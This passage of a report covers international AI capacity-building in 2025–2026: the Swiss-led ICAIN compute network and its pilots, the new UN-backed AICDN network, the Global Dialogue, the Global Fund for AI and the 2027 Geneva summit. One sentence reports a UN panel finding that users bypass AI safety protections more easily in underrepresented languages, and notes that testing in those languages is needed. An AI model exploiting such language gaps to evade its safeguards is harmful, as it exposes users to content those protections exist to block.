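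Mary-Anne Hartley, a professor who works on medical AI, said the partners share compute, data and people who know where a model would be useful. "Just like kind of CERN for AI, you can think of it like that," she said. She meant that researchers unite behind a purpose instead of competing, and she stressed that the network was decentralised.

Hartley also said that partners had donated resources, but that running the network and employing people cost money, and many were working "out of good will". She asked for common funding tied to measurable results, and later called funding "the only thing that's really stopping us". Her remarks point to a weakness in any scheme that relies on gifts in kind, since free GPU hours are of little use without money to pay the people who clean the data.

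The organisation was also behind schedule. According to *ICAIN*, a page by the Finnish founder, CSC, the network was due to be fully operational in early 2025. In July 2025 ITU still described Katharina Frey, who moderated the session, as ICAIN's "future" executive director. She held the post by February 2026, when Russo interviewed her.

### The separate Swiss language model

The other initiative presented on stage was the model later named Apertus, which researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL were developing under the Swiss National AI Institute. Mennatallah El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told the audience that it covered more than 1,000 languages and would come in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The developers would publish their steps as well as the finished model, so that others could repeat the work.

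Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, said in a recorded message that its Sea Lion team would use the Swiss language model to build AI for Southeast Asia. Teo credited "Swiss AI" and did not mention ICAIN. ITU's 2025 governance report mistakenly gave this partnership as an example of ICAIN's work. Swiss AI and ICAIN are easy to confuse because ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS back both, and the speakers moved quickly between them. The partnership is evidence of what the model can do for others, but it cannot be counted as something ICAIN delivered.

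ITU also wrote that ICAIN aims to open up "frontier AI capabilities" while "embedding oversight and accountability". None of the pilot projects involves training a frontier model, and nobody in the session described an oversight system.

### The pilot projects and their results

ICAIN had started five pilots by February 2026, according to Russo, who reported findings from only one, the weather project. What each pilot has produced matters because the Secretary-General had warned in the financing report that many pilots without a way to expand them can hold progress back.

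Maina's team at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya wants to give farmers better weather forecasts, since 95% of agriculture in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain. The team built a system around GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and ran it on Alps. They compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations across Africa and found rainfall and temperature errors about twice those typical for Europe. Teofilo Ligawa, Austin Kaburia and Maina published the work at the IST-Africa conference in Nairobi in 2025.

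Through ICAIN, CSCS provided the supercomputer and engineers who taught Maina's group to use it. The group had never worked on such a large machine. Russo did not report how many hours the group used.

Maina blames the training data. GraphCast learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather that does not always capture local African patterns. A separate study, *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa*, reports a similar gap in another AI model, Aurora, which performs worse over South Africa than over Europe and the United States. Maina proposes training GraphCast further on regional data, which would again require a supercomputer.

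This may close only part of the gap. Nath and Sow (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, also point to biases in the training data, and to model grids too coarse to show the storms that bring much of Africa's rain. They found that AI models improved on a leading conventional model by a median of about 5% for African rainfall. AI forecasts for Africa can therefore be much worse than those for Europe and still be slightly better than conventional ones.

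The pilot has therefore produced a useful measurement of a problem but has not yet solved it. In *Weather Monitoring*, Ligawa and Kaburia describe the broader goal as an app that gives African farmers local forecasts. They plan to combine ERA5 with readings from TAHMO, a network of nearly 800 stations on the continent.

Godliver Owomugisha of Busitema University in Uganda leads work on detecting crop diseases early, especially in cassava. In some cassava diseases, the edible root is already lost by the time the leaves look ill. A spectrometer measures the light from a leaf at many wavelengths, and a trained model can use those readings to find signs of infection that a person cannot see.

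Most of the published evidence is older than ICAIN. In *Early detection of plant diseases using spectral data*, Owomugisha, Nuwamanya and Quinn infected plants in a screen house and detected disease several weeks before symptoms appeared. Owomugisha, Mugagga and colleagues (2020) tested a cheap spectrometer that clips onto a phone in *A low-cost 3-D printed smartphone add-on spectrometer*, and found it better than random guessing but worse than an industrial instrument. Dhikusooka, Nuwamanya and colleagues (2023) described a later portable device in *A light spectrometer device for crop disease monitoring*, and credited several funders, including Data Science Africa.

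ICAIN thus joined a project that already had a method, a device and data. By November 2024 Owomugisha was testing a diagnosis app with farmers in Uganda, according to the Nordic Africa Institute's *AI could improve food security in Africa* (2024). ICAIN's specific contribution is hard to identify because Russo describes the pilot's aim but doesn't list what the network supplied.

**Medical and humanitarian language models.** Hartley presented two models in July 2025, both developed with the ICRC. Meditron is a procedure for adapting different general language models to medicine. Doctors test the result on a platform called MOOVE, where they can see its failures and submit corrections. Hartley said thousands of doctors were taking part. Legitron does something similar for international humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict, and lawyers were about to start testing it.

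She called such models "sovereign-able", meaning that a hospital or country could own its version and adapt it. This is her answer to dependence, but it works only if users have a machine that can run the model. Hartley gave no accuracy figures for either system and did not say how much of the computing came through ICAIN. EPFL researchers had released a first version of Meditron in November 2023, before the network existed.

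Russo lists only one pilot in this field. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the ICRC lead the project, which is on language models for humanitarian work. Its main difficulties are that conflict data is sensitive and training data from the global South is scarce.

The last two pilots are in education and need little computing. One teaches AI skills in farming communities in eastern Africa. The other, "The AI Driving License", grew out of a card game meant to teach people how computers solve problems and how to use AI fairly. El-Assady announced the game in July 2025 as a joint project with Data Science Africa. ICAIN's contribution was to introduce the partners. The work was just starting then, and the designers planned to try the game with different groups of users in Geneva and elsewhere.

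## The new network of AI centres and the Geneva meetings of 2026

A group of research centres launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the eve of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The network's full name repeats the phrase "centres for exchange and cooperation" in the Secretary-General's 2025 financing report. Its abbreviation, AICDN, evidently comes from the Advisory Body's older term, "capacity development network".

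### Who set up the network

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies promoted the network, and institutions from China, Senegal, India and other countries prepared it, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). The Chinese institution was the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which Fudan had opened in Shanghai a year earlier. The planners first met in person in Chennai, India, in November 2025. Zong (2026) writes in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* that the preparation took nearly two years, so it began around the time governments adopted the Compact.

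The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports instead that the network began as cooperation between a UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh, the Saudi data authority and Kenya, and then expanded. Each account gives the central role to the writer's own country. Both may be partly right, since Saudi Arabia and Kenya had promoted the idea in New York in September 2025, and China could still have played a large role in the drafting.

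Institutions from four African countries (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal), six Asian countries (Cambodia, China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam), Brazil and Germany signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony, as did a representative of the African Union. Zong counted 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations in the whole network. The German member, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, put the number of countries at more than 20 (HIIG (2026)).

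The network has UN support, but none of these accounts describes it as a UN agency or mentions money from the UN budget. Member states nominate the centres, as the German foreign office did with HIIG. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, closed the ceremony and promised his office's support for the network's main projects.

### China's two channels

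According to Fudan, its centre led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. It also made proposals on the charter, the priority projects and an "offer sheet" of what members can contribute. Other members may see its role differently. If Fudan's account is accurate, a Chinese university strongly influenced the rules that will govern how poorer countries request help and who responds.

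China's deputy representative to the UN in Geneva, Shen Jian, attended the launch. According to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), Shen said China would help the network expand its partnerships and called for more concrete cooperation on training and on applying the technology.

China was also building its own organisation. On 16 July, eleven days after the launch, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported. They included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reported that in October a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join and to explore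 further ways to cooperate on AI capacity-building. China can therefore offer its training and technology through the UN-backed network or through a body in which it has more influence. Countries in both, such as Brazil, can accept offers through either.

### Whether the members share compute

HIIG described the network as being in an "early, constitutive phase", with members still working out its structures and governance, although it also wrote that members "pool their expertise, computing capacity, datasets, models and training resources", which read literally means they were sharing compute from the first day. Fudan wrote that, as next steps, the members will develop courses together and promote open computing and open data infrastructure. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* also uses the future tense.

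Pooled compute is therefore best read as an aim, because the launch announcements do not name a machine, an amount of computing time or a team that has used any. The contributions they describe are research and training. HIIG offers research on the social side of AI and trains local experts to assess what AI applications do for the common good. Fudan's centre has run seminars and courses for officials and researchers.

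In *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact*, Mehdi Snene (2026), a senior adviser at the UN office, argues that closing the divide requires practical arrangements for open compute, data and models, and a way to match resources to needs. He adds that the network must produce projects with measurable results and "not exist merely for the sake of networking". For now, the hypothetical group in Malawi that needs 2,000 GPU hours for its speech model could find partners and courses through the network, but the announcements do not describe a procedure for requesting those hours.

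### The network compared with the 2024 proposal

| | Advisory Body's proposal, 2024 | Network as launched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | UN-affiliated centres, with universities and companies joining through them | Mostly universities, research centres and civil-society organisations, nominated by member states |
| Coverage | One or two centres in each region | Nearly 30 centres and organisations in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean |
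| Compute | Clusters at some centres, common access rules, and an office to broker spare hours | "Open computing" among the next steps |
| Training | Officials and social entrepreneurs first | Joint courses planned |
| Coordination | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | An interim secretariat, with support from the UN's digital office |
| Money | Partly from the global fund | No budget in the launch announcements |

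The network most resembles the proposal in its regional spread and emphasis on training, but falls furthest short on compute. The two members that have described their work in most detail are institutes for policy and social research, though others among the nearly 30 members may own computing clusters. A broker could eventually use the offer sheet to match spare computing hours with requests.

ICAIN's founders have the large computers that the new network seems to lack. In 2024, the Advisory Body wrote that ICAIN could help start such a network.

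The accounts by Fudan, Zong, HIIG, Xinhua and the Shanghai government do not name ICAIN, any of its seven founders, or any institution from Switzerland or Finland. They identify the home countries of only some members, so some of these institutions may still have joined. Kenya signed, and the chair of Data Science Africa works at a Kenyan university, but the accounts do not say which Kenyan centre joined. It is therefore unknown whether ICAIN or any of its founders belongs to the network. Member states nominate the centres, so the Swiss government could put forward ICAIN, or CSCS instead, at any time.

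### The Global Dialogue and AI for Good

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

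Capacity and infrastructure were among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary, which also stressed that countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not just access to it. ICAIN fits the development part well, since a team that adapts a model on Alps is developing AI rather than merely subscribing to it. The new network's courses for officials are more likely than ICAIN to teach the separate skill of governing AI.

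In a joint statement at the meeting, members praised the network's progress as a platform for cooperating, exchanging experience and supporting national AI strategies, Okaz reported.

The Dialogue could do little more than air such views. The General Assembly had set it up to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A co-chairs' summary of such a meeting does not commit any government to lend computing power or pay into a fund. The Dialogue will reconvene in New York in May 2027.

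Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications, spoke at the Dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for AI firmly grounded in human rights and for processes that give non-governmental groups a real role, and he warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. The agency report in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) mentions neither compute nor ICAIN. A Swiss computing project would have been out of place in a joint statement from a coalition concerned with freedom online.

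Rösti could speak more freely at AI for Good two days later, when he represented only Switzerland. He argued that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another", according to the text published by BAFU, the Swiss environment office. He ended by urging visitors to build new partnerships and by promoting the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027, rather than ICAIN. The same day he told reporters that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). That position does not conflict with lending supercomputers to African researchers, and such practical projects may appeal to a government wary of new rules.

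AI for Good also hosted the first meeting of a Global Commission co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff. The commission's members called for urgent action on trust, "equitable access" and practical uses of AI, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*.

In November the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which governments had agreed to create in the Compact, addressed what AI capacity consists of. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's brief, which holds that compute, models and training numbers are incomplete measures of capacity and that countries can benefit without building frontier models. Applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, and ICAIN's pilots are mostly of this type. The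 panel also found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Countries need test questions written with native speakers to find these faults, and this work requires people and time more than GPUs.

### The state of the Global Fund for AI

The Secretary-General's 2025 proposal set a target of $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund. It is uncertain whether governments have formally decided to create the fund, or how much anyone had pledged to it by December 2026.

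Developing countries may not have regarded the money as secure. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments needed to implement their commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress" (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). It was referring to AI commitments in general, so the remark does not show that the fund was empty.

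Positions on the fund itself are also unclear. China's statements in July and October supported capacity-building through the network and its own organisation, but did not promise money to a common fund. The EU's diplomatic service welcomed the Dialogue as a sign that countries increasingly see cooperation as essential, but this was not a pledge to contribute. The United States' position is unclear too, although rivalry with China would make a jointly financed fund harder to agree. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held that July, suggests that the rivalry was growing.

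### ICAIN's organisation in 2026

The Swiss government still presents ICAIN as active. The FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (7 July 2026) calls it "a strategic initiative to promote trusted, sovereign and fit-for-purpose AI". The FDFA says ICAIN lowers barriers so that governments, international organisations and researchers can build and run AI systems "on their own terms".

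This differs from the description at the 2024 launch, which listed the users as research teams with projects for the SDGs. The 2026 passage added governments and international organisations, did not mention the SDGs, and used "sovereign" as a selling point. The new wording suits the concern of many governments about depending on foreign technology companies, but it fits poorly with ICAIN's reliance on borrowed machines.

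ICAIN's membership is less clear than it was. The FDFA's article names CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and refers to the other members as "international partners". It does not name the Finnish centre CSC, ELLIS or Data Science Africa, probably only because it is about Switzerland. CSC still lists all seven founders, including itself, on its website. In July 2026 the same page also still said that ICAIN "plans to be a fully operational network by early 2025".

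Neither the FDFA nor CSC mentions a legal form, a budget or an open call for projects, although ETH Zurich (2024) had expected the set-up to be complete by 2025. ICAIN has run pilots and has had an executive director. But an outside research team could not learn from the two founders' descriptions how to apply, who decides or how much computing time is on offer.

ICAIN's leadership is also uncertain. Katharina (Nina) Frey was executive director in February 2026. On 1 April she moderated a discussion at a conference in Zurich, and the foundation ICT4Peace (2026) listed her as "from ICAIN, ETH". In June the State of Geneva's *AI diplomacy* (2026), the notice for a panel at AI for Good, listed her under the FDFA and did not mention ICAIN.

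Frey may have returned to the ministry, where she worked before joining ICAIN. RegHorizon's *Katharina Frey*, an older biography, traces the network to a Swiss call for trust and transparency in AI that she started with ETH Zurich while she was a diplomat. She may equally have held both posts, or the organisers may have used the affiliation that suited a panel on diplomacy. Two listings are not enough to show that ICAIN has lost its director.

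### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the two Swiss ministries' discussion paper for the cabinet, describes it as the fifth in a series that national governments have hosted since 2023, starting in Britain with a meeting on safety risks. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, the communications office's page on the event, lists the priorities as using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

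The government expects organising the summit to cost nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That sum does not cover computing time. Rösti's ministry leads the preparations, and the FDFA, which founded ICAIN, has a supporting role and does not control the agenda. In August the cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. People have often compared ICAIN to CERN, but ICTjournal's account of the appointment does not connect her task with shared computing.

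ICAIN could still be included in the programme. Rösti said in July that Switzerland wanted to emphasise developing countries' participation in AI. At the Zurich workshop in April, which ICT4Peace organised at the government's invitation, the 40 participants discussed which tools Switzerland could present as its own contributions, particularly tools that would help developing countries. ICAIN is an obvious candidate, and Frey moderated one of the workshop's two groups. But ICTjournal's August report on the plans mentions neither shared compute nor ICAIN. India and Switzerland discussed access to computing infrastructure in December 2026, but the report of those talks does not mention ICAIN either.
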